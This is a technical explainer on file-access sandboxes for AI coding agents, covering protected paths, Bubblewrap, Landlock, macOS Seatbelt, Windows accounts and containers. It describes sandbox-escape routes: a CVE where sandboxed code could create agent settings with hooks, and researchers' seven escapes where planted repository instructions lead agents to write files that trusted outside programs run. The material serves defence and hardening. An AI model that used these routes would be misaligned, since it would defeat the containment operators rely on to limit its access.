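When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside the sandbox. Anthropic recommends adding the missing path to the `allowWrite` setting if that is enough, because the command then stays in the sandbox. For Codex, OpenAI suggests that a rule letting a specific command run outside the sandbox is "often a better fit than broadly expanding access". Anthropic is comparing such an exemption with one extra path, and OpenAI is comparing it with much wider access, so the recommendations conflict less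 than they seem to. If the command only needs to write to one known directory, adding the path grants less access than exempting the command. An exempt command in Claude Code has all the user's access, and if it runs a script from the project, the agent can edit that script first.

Claude Code users may also have approved retries outside the sandbox without realising it. A rule that allows every command starting with `curl` also lets a failed `curl` command run again unsandboxed without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off these retries.

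### Who may widen the policy

A policy often comes from several files, and together they can allow more than any one of their authors intended. In OpenAI's example, an organisation's configuration and a user's configuration each add a folder to the same profile, and Codex applies the profile's rules to both folders. Claude Code also combines the writable paths from its settings files. Reviewers therefore have to check the combined policy, which Claude Code displays in its `/sandbox` panel.

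Settings from a repository are the least trustworthy, because they arrive with code that someone else may have written. In Claude Code, a repository can't turn off file isolation; only the user's own settings, an administrator's settings or a command-line option can. Once an administrator has set any file rules, only the administrator can turn it off. A repository can still add writable paths unless an administrator has locked the sandbox, for example by turning off retries outside it.

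Even with that lock, developers can add writable paths in their own settings. Anthropic lets administrators stop developers from adding readable paths, but not writable ones. This matters if an organisation wants an approved record for every write grant, but matters less for protecting a laptop from its owner, who can already write to the same paths from an ordinary terminal.

Docker's *Organization filesystem access policies* describes how organisations can restrict which folders developers share with Docker's agent sandboxes. By default, developers can share any folder on their computer. When an organisation enforces a policy, they can share only the folders it allows and cannot add their own rules. These rules apply to whole folders, so they don't protect individual files inside a folder that the agent can write to.

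Codex administrators can list the permission profiles that users may select. Codex then refuses every other profile, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions. Configuration files can add entries to an existing profile, so administrators should also test whether users can widen an approved profile without changing its name.

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the company gives its own staff a common baseline, tests variations by team, and can log each approval decision. An administrator can use such a log to find the paths people repeatedly approve, then redirect the tool or add a documented grant. The example job has no user to approve anything while it runs. Its operator keeps the profile and the record outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot edit them, and updates both before a later run can write to a new path.

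## Which files inside a writable directory still need protection?

Nothing inside the example job's writable areas needs extra protection, because both start empty, the system deletes `/tmp` after the job, and only the collector reads `/out`. A coding agent, however, usually gets write access to an existing project. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up the scripts behind the price report and lets it change anything in the project folder, `~/price-report`. Besides the scripts, this folder holds files that set which programs Git, the code editor and the agent itself start. If the agent edits one of these files, the change has no effect until a program outside the sandbox loads the file and acts on it with all of the programmer's access.

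A program outside the sandbox may read files the agent wrote and follow them as instructions. Coding agents guard against the best-known cases with protected paths, which stay read-only although the directory around them is writable. Choosing which paths to protect is hard because projects don't clearly separate data from instructions. Even files the agent is supposed to write, such as new scripts, become instructions when the programmer runs them.

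### Files that other programs run

| Kind of file | Examples | Outside reader | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version-control hooks and settings | `.git/hooks`, `.git/config` | Git | At a commit, or when it checks for changed files |
| Editor tasks | `.vscode`, `.idea` | The code editor | When the user opens the folder or starts a task |
| Agent settings | `.claude`, `.codex`, `.mcp.json` | The agent's own program | At the next session |
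| Shell startup files | `.bashrc`, `.zshrc` | The command shell | When the user opens a terminal |
| Language environments | A Python virtual environment | An editor extension, or the user | When it looks for a Python interpreter |
| Build scripts | `Makefile`, `build.rs` | A build tool | At the next build |

A Git hook is a script that Git runs automatically at a set moment, such as just before a commit. Agent settings can also contain hooks, which the agent's program runs at moments such as the start of a session. A virtual environment is a folder with a project's own copy of Python and its packages, so an editor looking for the right Python interpreter may run a program from inside the project.

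Some programs act on files in a writable directory before the user decides to run anything. Zed points out that a shell prompt showing a repository's state may run Git every time it appears. Rust projects can contain procedural macros, which are code that runs during compilation. The language server rust-analyzer, which checks code as the user types, automatically builds and runs these macros outside Zed's sandbox.

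Shell startup files normally take effect only in the home directory, so protecting them inside a project mainly helps when someone starts the agent in the home directory itself.

### What Claude Code, Codex and Zed protect

The three products disagree about how much of a project to protect.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Zed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git | `hooks` and `config` in `.git`, and files that would make the project folder itself a repository | All of `.git` | All Git metadata |
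| Agent settings | `.mcp.json`, most of `~/.claude`, and the settings, skills, commands and hooks in the project's `.claude` | `.codex` and `.agents` | None listed |
| Editor and shell files | `.vscode`, `.idea`, `.gitconfig` and shell startup files | None by default | None listed |
| Main cost to the user | Some merges and checkouts fail | Commits fail | Commits fail |

Anthropic explains that a command able to edit Claude Code's settings could give itself more permissions, or add a hook or tool server that Claude Code would start outside the sandbox. Users cannot exempt individual paths from the list of protected paths, even by explicitly granting write access, and can only turn off file isolation altogether.

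Claude Code leaves most of `.git` writable so the agent can commit its work, but it protects `.git/config`, so commands that change that file, such as `git remote add`, fail. A merge can also fail if a colleague's branch changes a file in `.claude/skills`, because Git can't replace the protected copy and stops with the error "unable to unlink old". The user can approve a retry outside the sandbox or run the merge in another terminal. Both put the colleague's version into use, so the user should read it first.

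The entry for the project folder itself covers bare repositories, which keep Git's data at the top level instead of in `.git`. A sandboxed command could turn the project into a bare repository and choose its settings, so Claude Code blocks writes to a top-level file named `config`, whether or not the folder looks like a repository. On Linux, it also deletes a top-level `HEAD` file, `objects` directory or `refs` directory if a sandboxed command creates one, so a script that saves 3D models in a new `objects` folder there would lose them.

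OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex protects everything under `.git`. If `.git` is a file that points to a Git directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. Protecting the whole directory is simpler and safer than choosing individual files inside it, but `git commit` has to write there, so the agent cannot commit without permission to leave the sandbox. Zed blocks the same writes even when the user has approved unrestricted file access, so the user has to make the commit or let the agent run the command without a sandbox.

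Allowing commits outside the sandbox may grant more access than the user expects. Many projects have a hook that runs the tests before each commit. If the agent has just edited the tests, committing outside the sandbox runs the agent's code with full access, even though the hook file hasn't changed. In these projects, it is safer to run the tests in the sandbox first and then commit with `git commit --no-verify`, which skips the pre-commit hook.

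These sandbox rules don't cover the built-in editing tools in Claude Code and Zed. Claude Code's permission system has a separate list of protected paths for its editing tools, and Zed's editing tool follows Zed's tool permissions. A user who relies on protected paths therefore has to check both the sandbox rules and the tool permissions.

The lists also focus on each company's own settings. Codex doesn't protect `.claude` by default, and Claude Code's documented list doesn't include `.codex`. A programmer who uses both agents in one project should add a rule such as `".claude" = "read"` in Codex and a `denyWrite` entry for `.codex` in Claude Code. The Codex rule has the same form as OpenAI's example for `.devcontainer`, a folder of settings for development containers.

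### Protecting a file that does not exist

Protecting a missing file is harder than protecting an existing one, because the sandbox has to prevent its creation. Claude Code's Linux sandbox failed to do this, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The sandbox made `.claude/settings.local.json` read-only but did not protect `.claude/settings.json`, in the same writable directory, if that file was missing at startup. Malicious code in the sandbox could therefore create the file and add hooks, which would run with the user's full access the next time Claude Code started.

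GitHub rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 for severity. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.2, and OSV's *GHSA-ff64-7w26-62rf* (2026) says that users with automatic updates received the fix automatically. Anthropic knows better than anyone which files Claude Code loads, and its developers had protected a neighbouring file, but they missed one state the file could be in, which is easier to overlook than a filename.

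On Linux, Claude Code, Codex and Zed all use Bubblewrap, a program that builds a private set of mounts. The problem is worse there because a read-only mount can only cover a file or directory that already exists. The macOS sandbox compares each request with a list of paths, so it can block the creation of a file that doesn't exist yet.

On Linux, according to Anthropic, Claude Code protects a missing path by putting an empty read-only file there while a sandboxed command runs, then removing it afterwards. If the session is killed before this cleanup, the placeholder stays and later sessions make it read-only again. Claude Code then cannot save the user's choice of "Yes, and don't ask again" at a permission prompt. The `claude doctor` command lists leftover placeholders, and the user can delete them when no other session is running in the project. Versions before 2.1.257 left the same files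 behind without a warning.

Placeholders can also confuse programs inside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox uses an open-source package that also works with other agents. A user of one such agent found that placeholders for `.bashrc`, `.gitconfig`, `.vscode` and other files the project had never contained were visible to every command. `git status` listed them as new files, and `git add .` failed because they were not regular files. In *Preserve ENOENT for missing mandatory deny paths*, outside contributor n01e0 (2026) proposed creating placeholders only for paths that users explicitly protect. Missing paths on the package's built-in list would stay missing. The affected user applied the change, and both Git commands worked.

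The proposal fixes an everyday nuisance, but it would let sandboxed code create any missing file on the built-in list. This is the same kind of gap as in CVE-2026-25725, unless the agent that uses the package adds explicit rules for its own settings. As n01e0 points out, the underlying limit is that Bubblewrap's mounts cannot leave a path missing and also prevent its creation.

Michael Bolin, a Codex developer, explained in April 2026 that a placeholder named `.git` would be visible outside the sandbox and could change which repository Git detects. Codex on Linux therefore skips missing `.git` and `.agents` directories but still protects a missing `.codex`, so that creating a project's first Codex settings needs approval. This is a sensible compromise, because Codex's own settings are the most direct way for a command to widen its access, but it leaves new `.git` directories unprotected.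 Zed warns of the same gap on Linux, where an agent with access to an ordinary folder could turn it into a repository.

A user can close most of these gaps by creating the files before the agent starts. Running `git init` in a new project gives the sandbox a `.git` directory to protect, and creating an empty `.agents` directory does the same for Codex. When a folder has no version control, OpenAI has Codex recommend read-only mode, which also prevents the agent from creating anything there.

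### Seven escapes in four products

In July 2026 the security company Pillar published a series on how coding agents can get around their sandboxes. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven cases in four products: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They write that in almost every case the agent got around the sandbox without breaking it, by writing something that a trusted program outside later ran, loaded or accepted as safe.

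Four of the seven cases fit that description closely. They involved a Python environment, Git data, a hook setting and an editor task, and three of them were in Cursor. The other three cases involved a macOS policy that allowed everything it did not forbid, a Git command that the agent's program wrongly treated as harmless, and a background service with wide access to the machine. The service affected three of the products. Better path protection would have helped with the first four cases but probably not with the other three, which need a stricter system policy, closer checks on command arguments and no access to the service.

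One of the Cursor cases involved hook settings in `.claude`, a folder that belongs to another company's agent. A vendor that protected only its own settings would have missed that folder. In another case, the Git data were in a directory with a different name, so a rule about `.git` did not apply.

Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven cases as fixed, including one for which OpenAI paid a bounty. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their priority because the flaws were hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository with hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either flaw.

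Google is right that the attacks depend on what the user opens, and the model also has to follow the hidden instructions. But programmers routinely open unfamiliar repositories, often because they want an agent to explain the code, so Google's point is a weak reason to leave a flaw unfixed. Pillar sells software that monitors agents on company computers, so it benefits when the problem looks large, but the vendors' fixes and advisories confirm most of its findings.

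### A denylist inside a write grant

A rule that lets an agent write anywhere in a project except certain paths has the same weakness as any denylist, which is that a missing entry causes no error. Zed calls the list of ways to get code run outside its sandbox "almost endless". Confining writes to a small project folder doesn't limit the damage much either, because a program outside the sandbox that reads those files may have access to the whole machine.

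A list of protected paths is still worth having. An agent's developers can find every settings file that their own program loads, so the list can be nearly complete for those files, although CVE-2026-25725 shows that developers can get it wrong. Protecting files that agents seldom need to change, such as hooks, also rarely disrupts their work. The list is much less reliable for other companies' editors and extensions, which can start loading a new file after any update.

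Build scripts are the hardest case. Suppose `~/price-report` has a Makefile, a file of build commands, and `make report` runs `src/load.py`. The sandbox can easily protect the Makefile, but the agent's task is to change `src/load.py`, and whatever it writes there will run with the programmer's full access the next time the programmer runs `make report`. If the task is to repair the build, the agent needs to write to the Makefile too.

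For many projects, an operator can replace the list with narrower write grants. A Codex profile could make the project read-only except for its source folder:

```toml
[permissions.price-report-edit.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.price-report-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"src" = "write"
```

These rules stop the agent from creating or changing `.git`, `.vscode` or `.claude` at the top of the project, so the operator doesn't need to list them or create placeholders for them. Tools that write lock files or caches at the top level will fail until the operator redirects those files. The profile still doesn't protect `src/load.py`, and no other path rule could protect it while letting the agent do its job.

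### Working on a copy

Another approach is to keep the agent's changes away from anything outside the sandbox until somebody has reviewed them. In Docker's sandbox, the agent works in a clone of the repository, and the user fetches its commits into the real one. Git transfers the committed files but not the clone's hooks, local settings or ignored files, which usually include virtual environments. The user therefore doesn't have to inspect any of these.

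Reviewing changes in the original folder gives weaker protection. Zed advises users to look at the diff, the list of changed lines, before they commit. But a diff doesn't show ignored files or anything inside `.git`. A language server may also run the new code before the user has read it, so Zed suggests disabling language servers that execute code from the project.

A fetched commit can still contain editor tasks, agent settings and build scripts, so the method depends on how carefully someone reads it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The figure doesn't measure how many bad changes reviewers miss, because reading a diff is a different activity and many of those prompts were probably harmless, but it does suggest keeping the review short. A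 script can show the reviewer changes to hooks, tasks, settings and build files first. OpenAI recommends starting from a clean repository and committing often, which also keeps each diff small.

A reviewer can learn a lot from the diff of a ten-line Makefile change. A line that adds a package is harder to judge, because the package may have its own build script, which the diff doesn't show. Reviewers also like to run a program before accepting it, and if they do so on their own computer, the agent's code gets full access before the review is over.

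### Restricting the outside readers

Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same policy as the agent wherever possible. The programmer could run `make report`, the tests and the language server in one container with only the project folder and a limited network connection. Malicious code in `src/load.py` could then damage the project, but the agent could already do that, and the code could not read the home directory. For build scripts, this works much better than a list of protected paths because nobody has to recognise the dangerous file.

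Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine for a single boundary, which also restricts its hooks and local tool servers. But an editor on the host that opens the same folder still reads its files from outside that boundary. Development containers help by moving the editor's terminal and most of its extensions inside. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in such a container, a malicious project can send out anything accessible there, including the user's Codex credentials.

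Some helpers are difficult to run inside a sandbox. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork's local tool servers inside the virtual machine and later moved them out. It says the servers were harder to audit inside, broke when the virtual machine's software changed, and sometimes had to work with a database or another program on the host. Administrators now decide which servers to allow, as they would with other software.

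A program that reads project files from outside the sandbox can also wait for the user's approval before loading them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code acting on files in a project before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, a hook that came with a cloned repository would run at startup. Blocking the agent from writing to protected paths cannot prevent this, because the file was there before the agent started. The fix was to wait for the user's answer before loading the project's settings. However, that answer applies to the folder rather than to each file, so a user who trusted `~/price-report` last month has not approved a settings file that an agent created there today.

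Some programs eventually need more access than the agent had. Publishing a package requires a password, and the finished price-report program may run on a company server that holds customer records. Before either step, the programmer has to review the code or rebuild it from a reviewed version, because a restricted build limits what the code can do only during the build.

### Recording which files the agent wrote

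A third approach leaves the files writable and records who created or changed each one. Cohen and colleagues want products to distinguish files made by the user, files that came with the repository and files made by the agent. Pillar's own product records what an agent wrote, which unsandboxed program read it, and whether that program then started something. The company argues that this catches unfamiliar attack routes because nobody has to know in advance which setting is dangerous.

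A record doesn't stop anything unless a program checks it before acting. An editor could ask the user before running a task that an agent created. This prompt would be useful in `~/price-report`, where the agent had no reason to create editor tasks, and it would appear rarely enough that users would read it. A similar prompt for builds would be nearly useless. The programmer asked the agent to write `src/load.py`, so every `make report` would trigger the prompt, and the programmer would soon approve it out of habit.

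The record can also show the wrong origin for a file. If the agent commits a file and the user later switches branches, Git writes a fresh copy, and a monitor that uses only the last program to write the file will attribute it to Git. The same error occurs when a code formatter rewrites the agent's script. To prevent this, the monitor would have to track the contents through each step.

Records are more useful after something has gone wrong. If the programmer finds a malicious line in `src/load.py`, they can use the record to see when the agent wrote it and which builds ran it afterwards, and so work out which passwords to replace. The record has to be stored where neither the agent nor those builds can change it.

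## How does the operating system enforce these rules?

The launcher, the program that starts the job, has to translate each permission profile into restrictions that the operating system can apply, because the kernel doesn't read the profiles. On Linux, the launcher can give the job its own set of mounts, attach access rules to the job's processes, or do both. macOS and Windows have their own mechanisms. Containers, virtual machines and WebAssembly put more software between the job and the host's files.

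### Building a file tree with Bubblewrap

Bubblewrap starts a command in a mount namespace, which is Linux's name for a private set of mounts. Zed gives about the simplest possible example:

```bash
bwrap --ro-bind / / -- echo hello
```

The `--ro-bind` option makes a read-only bind mount. Here it mounts the computer's whole filesystem in its usual place, because otherwise the sandbox would be empty and Bubblewrap couldn't find `echo`. The `--bind` option makes a writable bind mount. Bubblewrap makes the mounts in the order they appear in the command, and a later mount covers whatever was already at the same place.

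The agent that edits the scripts in `~/price-report` needs only three mounts from the host:

```bash
bwrap \
  --ro-bind / / \
  --bind ~/price-report ~/price-report \
  --ro-bind ~/price-report/.git ~/price-report/.git \
  --dev /dev --proc /proc \
  --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
  -- bash
```

This makes the whole filesystem read-only, then makes the project folder writable, and then makes `.git` read-only again. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex builds its Linux sandbox in the same order. The remaining options supply basic devices such as `/dev/null`, hide other programs' processes and block network access.

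The example job should see much less of the machine. Bubblewrap starts from an empty tree, so the operator can leave out the host's root directory and add only what the job needs:

```bash
bwrap \
  --ro-bind /usr /usr \
  --symlink usr/bin /bin \
  --symlink usr/lib /lib \
  --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
  --ro-bind /srv/prices /task/data \
  --ro-bind /srv/tests /task/tests \
  --bind /srv/job/out /out \
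  --bind /srv/job/scratch /tmp \
  --dev /dev --proc /proc \
  --remount-ro /dev --remount-ro / \
  --unshare-all --unshare-user --disable-userns \
  -- run-job
```

`run-job` stands for a program under `/usr` that starts the analysis. Home directories, keys and other jobs' files have no path in this tree. The host must already cap the sizes of `/srv/job/out` and `/srv/job/scratch`, because a bind mount has no size limit of its own.

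Bubblewrap creates the sandbox's root directory and `/dev` in memory, and the job can write to both unless the operator makes them read-only with `--remount-ro`. Both `--remount-ro` options are easy to forget. Without them, the job would have two extra writable areas that nobody listed or capped, and it could rename `/task` and build a false one.

Changing mounts normally requires administrator rights. Bubblewrap avoids this requirement by creating a user namespace, in which an ordinary user has root's powers over that namespace's own mounts, and it drops those powers before starting the job. The `--disable-userns` option stops the job from regaining them by creating another user namespace. Without this option, the job still couldn't make `/task/data` writable, because Linux locks the read-only flag on mounts copied from the outer namespace, but it could mount altered prices over `/task/data`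 for the programs it starts.

Some Linux distributions restrict user namespaces because these namespaces let ordinary users reach kernel code that otherwise only root could use and that may contain bugs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* recommends installing the distribution's own Bubblewrap package, but it also gives a command that lifts the restriction. The package is the better choice where it works, because the command lifts the restriction for every program on the machine.

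### Overlapping rules and mount order

A profile can contain rules for a directory and for paths inside it. If these rules conflict, Codex applies the one with the more specific path. If two rules have the same path, `deny` overrides `write`, and `write` overrides `read`. OpenAI's example makes `/repo` writable, denies `/repo/a` and makes `/repo/a/b` writable. The job can then change most of the repository, but it can't read or change anything in `/repo/a` except the folder `b`, which it can write to.

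The order of the lines in the profile doesn't matter, because Codex sorts the paths before it makes the mounts. Bubblewrap itself does no sorting. To deny a directory, the launcher mounts an empty one over it, and the result depends on when that happens:

| Order of the mounts | `/repo` | `/repo/a` | `/repo/a/b` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open `/repo`, hide `/repo/a`, open `/repo/a/b` | Writable | Hidden | Writable |
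| Open `/repo`, open `/repo/a/b`, hide `/repo/a` | Writable | Hidden | Hidden |
| Hide `/repo/a`, open `/repo/a/b`, open `/repo` | Writable | Writable | Writable |

If the launcher hides `/repo/a` last, the job can't find a folder it needs, and somebody soon notices. Opening `/repo` last is much worse, because the new mount covers the earlier ones and exposes the original `/repo/a` with full write access, without an error. The same mistake in the project sandbox would leave `.git` writable. In March 2026 OpenAI added tests to check that Codex blocks protected paths again after making the directories around them writable.

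Other tools resolve the same overlap differently. In Anthropic's runtime for sandboxing whole programs, `denyWrite` always takes precedence over `allowWrite`. If `/repo/a` is on the deny list, `/repo/a/b` is not writable even if the allow list includes it. Anthropic's rule is easier to check because nothing below a denied directory is writable, but OpenAI's can express more policies. Copying a policy line by line from one tool to the other can change the meaning of nested rules, so anyone who does this has to check them.

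### Attaching rules to a process with Landlock

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a program restrict itself without root and without changing the file tree. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's documentation of the feature, explains how a launcher uses it. The launcher creates a ruleset that lists the kinds of access to control, which the kernel will refuse unless a rule allows them. It then adds rules, each allowing some kinds of access to one directory and everything below it. Finally, it gives up the ability to gain new privileges, applies the ruleset to itself and starts the job.

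Salaün lists 17 kinds of file access, so Landlock can make finer distinctions than a mount, which is either read-only or writable. The example job could have these rules:

| Path | What the job may do |
|---|---|
| `/usr` | Read files, list directories, run programs |
| `/task` | Read files, list directories |
| `/out` | Read, list and write; create and delete regular files |
| `/tmp` | The same as in `/out`, and create and delete directories |
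| `/dev/null` | Read and write |

The rule for `/out` doesn't allow symbolic links or named pipes, so the kernel blocks the job from creating them there. A hostile job could otherwise use either against the collector. The job can still save its results as `results.tmp` and rename the file, because renaming within one directory needs only the rights to delete and create regular files. The collector should keep its own checks in case somebody later starts the job without these rules.

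Overwriting a file normally means emptying it first, and Landlock has separate rights for emptying a file and writing to it. A program can empty a file without the right to write to it. Salaün therefore advises launchers to control both rights, and to grant both or neither.

Every process the job starts inherits the job's restrictions, and no process can remove them. A process can add another ruleset, up to 16 in all, and the kernel then allows only what every ruleset allows. For example, an agent could confine itself to `~/price-report` and `/tmp` when it starts, then confine each test command to `/tmp`.

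Landlock doesn't restrict reading from or writing to files that were already open when the launcher applied the rules, so the launcher should close any file the job doesn't need. In a program with several threads (parts that run at the same time), the rules normally cover only the thread that applies them and anything that thread starts later. Newer kernels have an option to apply the rules to all threads at once.

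### What Landlock leaves uncovered

According to Salaün, Landlock cannot yet restrict several groups of file operations, including those that change a file's permissions (`chmod`), owner (`chown`), extra labels (`setxattr`) or timestamps (`utime`), look up facts about it (`stat`), or lock it (`flock`). A job that can write only to `/out` and `/tmp` could still run `chmod a+r` on the user's SSH key and let every account on the computer read it, or take away the user's own access to a project. It could also use `stat` to find out whether a file exists and how large it is, if it can guess the path.

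Mounts enforce most of these rules. The kernel blocks changes to permissions, owners, labels and timestamps on a read-only mount, and a program can't run `stat` on a file that has no path in its sandbox.

Since version 9 of its programming interface, Landlock can block connections to sockets that a program outside the sandbox created, which read-only mounts can't do. A socket is a special file through which local programs exchange messages. If the user is allowed to control Docker, a job that reaches Docker's socket can ask for a new container with the home directory mounted as writable. The example job's tree contains no sockets from outside the sandbox, so this protection mainly matters for a sandbox that exposes the computer's whole filesystem to the job.

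Landlock can't make an exception inside a directory it has granted access to. The kernel allows an access if a rule on the file or any directory above it allows it, so a read-only rule for `~/price-report/.git` has no effect when another rule makes `~/price-report` writable. The launcher could instead grant write access to each of the project's other folders separately. But then the agent couldn't create a new file at the top of the project, because that requires a right on the project folder itself, which `.git` would inherit.

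Suess (2026), in *[PATCH v8 00/10] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, proposes a new flag that would make the kernel ignore the rights a path inherits from the directories above it. The flag would also stop the job from renaming or removing the protected path or any directory above it. Otherwise the job could move a protected directory before finishing, and the next sandbox would protect the wrong directory. In Suess's example, `/` is writable and `/a/b/c` is read-only. Creating a file in `c` or renaming `/a` fails, but creating `/a/good` works.

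Suess first proposed the flag in November 2025 and had reached a ninth version by June 2026. In that version, Suess warns that the kernel checks the directories above a protected path only on a best-effort basis, because another program may rename one of them during the check. The kernel documentation dated October 2026 does not list the flag, and the only flag it lists for a new rule silences log messages. For now, a policy that protects paths inside a writable directory needs an additional mechanism.

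### How Codex moved from Landlock to mounts

Codex's developers ran into this limit with `.git`. OpenAI's *linux sandbox* records a change on 14 January 2026 that used mounts to make the protected folders read-only before applying Landlock. The mounts had to come first because Landlock blocks later changes to them. A job could write to a file only if both the mount and the Landlock rules allowed it.

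OpenAI removed the mounts the next day, so Codex relied on Landlock alone again. Version 0.115.0 then made Bubblewrap the default on Linux, according to OpenAI. Landlock with mount protections remains a fallback only for policies that Codex's older settings can express. Codex uses Bubblewrap to enforce rules like those for `/repo/a/b`, where a later mount can make the exception.

Codex's history supports using mounts for the main structure of a policy, but it doesn't rule out Landlock. The example job can use both if a small launcher inside the Bubblewrap sandbox applies the Landlock rules just before the analysis starts. The mounts then hide the rest of the computer, and Landlock stops the analysis from creating links or pipes in `/out`.

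### macOS and Windows

Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, compares each request with a policy instead of building a separate file tree. The policy can make exceptions inside a writable directory, as Codex's policy does for `.git` and `.codex`.

Checking each request also protects files created after launch. If an agent on a Mac clones a library into `~/price-report`, Anthropic's runtime protects the clone's Git hooks. On Linux, the runtime lists protected paths only once, at launch, so it doesn't protect those hooks. Anthropic therefore advises Linux users to review whatever an unattended session created.

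Seatbelt follows any symbolic links, then checks the file's real location against its rules. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a write grant for `/tmp` has to specify `/private/tmp`.

Zed, Claude Code and Codex all depend on Seatbelt. The command that starts Seatbelt, `sandbox-exec`, is a legacy interface that Apple has deprecated, according to the documentation of ai-jail, a small sandboxing tool. The command still works and needs no extra software, but its deprecation is a reason to check the policy again after each macOS upgrade.

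On Windows, a sandbox can run the job under a separate account with few rights. Each file and folder has an access control list, which records what particular users and groups may do with it. The operator lets the job's account read the inputs and write to the output folder. A deny entry on `.git` can override the write access that `.git` inherits from the project folder. The account must not have the right to delete anything inside the project folder, because that right would let it delete an item despite a deny entry on that item.

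These entries are stored with the files, so they remain after the job ends unless the launcher removes them. A new account can also read any file that all users can read, so the operator has to check existing permissions. A Bubblewrap sandbox, by contrast, can start from an empty directory tree.

Codex's stronger Windows mode, `elevated`, can use such accounts together with file permissions and firewall rules. OpenAI describes the `unelevated` mode as a fallback that has weaker network isolation and can't enforce every combination of nested rules. Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't support native Windows, and Zed's works only in WSL, which runs Linux programs on Windows. Codex can also use WSL 2, but not WSL 1, because WSL 1 can't create the user namespaces that Bubblewrap needs.

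### Kernel rules and a supervisor in Sandlock

Some rules depend on what a program is about to do, which the launcher can't know in advance. In Sandlock, the tool that can capture a command's file changes for later approval, Wang and Zheng leave a decision to the kernel if it can be made before the command starts, and send it to a supervising process if it depends on the details of a particular request.

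Sandlock first creates a child process and holds it before it can run any of the job's code. Landlock restricts the files and network ports that the child can use. Then seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls, blocks some types of call, passes a few types to the supervisor and allows the rest. The child starts the job's command only when the supervisor is ready.

Suppose a job is allowed to contact one named server. Landlock can restrict the port number but not the server, so seccomp stops the connection request and passes it to the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. If it approved the original request instead, another thread in the job could replace the address between the check and the connection.

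File paths have the same problem, so Wang and Zheng leave path permissions to Landlock, which checks the file the kernel is actually opening. Sandlock's fixed path rules therefore have Landlock's limits. For example, they can't make exceptions inside a granted directory. If neither layer can enforce a rule safely, Sandlock refuses the operation.

Wang and Zheng report a startup time of about 6 ms for `/bin/echo` in Sandlock, with Sandlock itself accounting for about 5 ms. Docker took 44 times as long, or roughly 260 ms. Each figure is the median of 20 runs, after a warm-up, on a computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. Their comparison table lists Docker at about 300 ms under the heading "rootless", although the timed test used ordinary Docker, which runs as root. The table also lists about 30 ms for Bubblewrap and Firejail (a similar tool), 100 ms for Firecracker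 (a system of small virtual machines) and 200 ms for gVisor. Wang and Zheng describe no test behind those three figures, so they are only rough guides.

An agent that runs 200 short commands would take about a minute to start them all if it used a new container for each, compared with just over a second in Sandlock. Running all 200 in one container would remove most of that difference, so Sandlock's speed matters most when each command needs its own file policy. The example job starts once and then analyses 2 GB of data, so saving a quarter of a second at startup makes no practical difference.

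Sandlock also had almost no effect on the speed of Redis, a database that works mainly in memory. Redis handled about 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, while in Docker it reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. That test used only the default fixed rules, so it provides little evidence about a build that opens thousands of files while the supervisor captures every change, because each of those requests goes through another process. Wang and Zheng measured the effect of this extra step on network messages, where it raised the time for a small exchange from 20 to 55 microseconds.

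The supervisor also enforces the memory and process limits, which Wang and Zheng say are better suited to stopping accidental overuse than deliberate attacks. The memory limit counts the address space a program requests, not the memory it uses, so a program that reserves far more than it needs can reach the limit before it has used that much memory. They also say that Sandlock isn't designed to protect against kernel vulnerabilities, and recommend a small virtual machine for running hostile code from people who share a server.

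### Containers and gVisor

A container uses the same mounts and namespaces as Bubblewrap and adds an image, which is a packaged set of programs and libraries. The example job's file policy looks almost the same in Docker. Docker orders mounts differently, but it can also put a read-only mount inside a writable one.

An image makes it easier to give every run the same Python libraries. But the operator has to keep the image up to date and trust Docker's background service, which normally runs as root. Docker can run without root, but Wang and Zheng note that this needs user namespaces and some extra configuration. A container is a good choice for the example job if the operator already uses containers. Otherwise, Bubblewrap is simpler.

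Anthropic considers Claude Code's command sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work because it doesn't cover the agent's built-in file tools, hooks or tool servers. A container around the whole agent covers all of these. Users can also run the command sandbox inside the container, but they have to use a weaker version of it if the container has no extra privileges.

Bubblewrap, Landlock, Sandlock and ordinary containers all let the job make system calls to the host's kernel. A bug in that kernel could let hostile code escape, even if the path rules are carefully written. gVisor reduces this risk by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the job and the host. The second kernel handles most of the job's system calls itself and makes a smaller range of system calls to the host's kernel.

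gVisor runs containers, so the operator can keep the same mounts. It doesn't make a file policy any more precise, and a writable project folder is just as writable. The price is slower system calls and occasional incompatibility, which Wang and Zheng consider a particular problem for build tools. gVisor makes more sense for a service that runs strangers' code than for a programmer's own nightly report.

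### Virtual machines with shared folders

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a hostile job that takes over that kernel still has to break out through the hypervisor or one of the machine's connections to the host. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation among its options. But a shared folder is one of those connections, because a program on the host carries out the machine's file operations there. The operator has to trust that program not to access files outside the folder.

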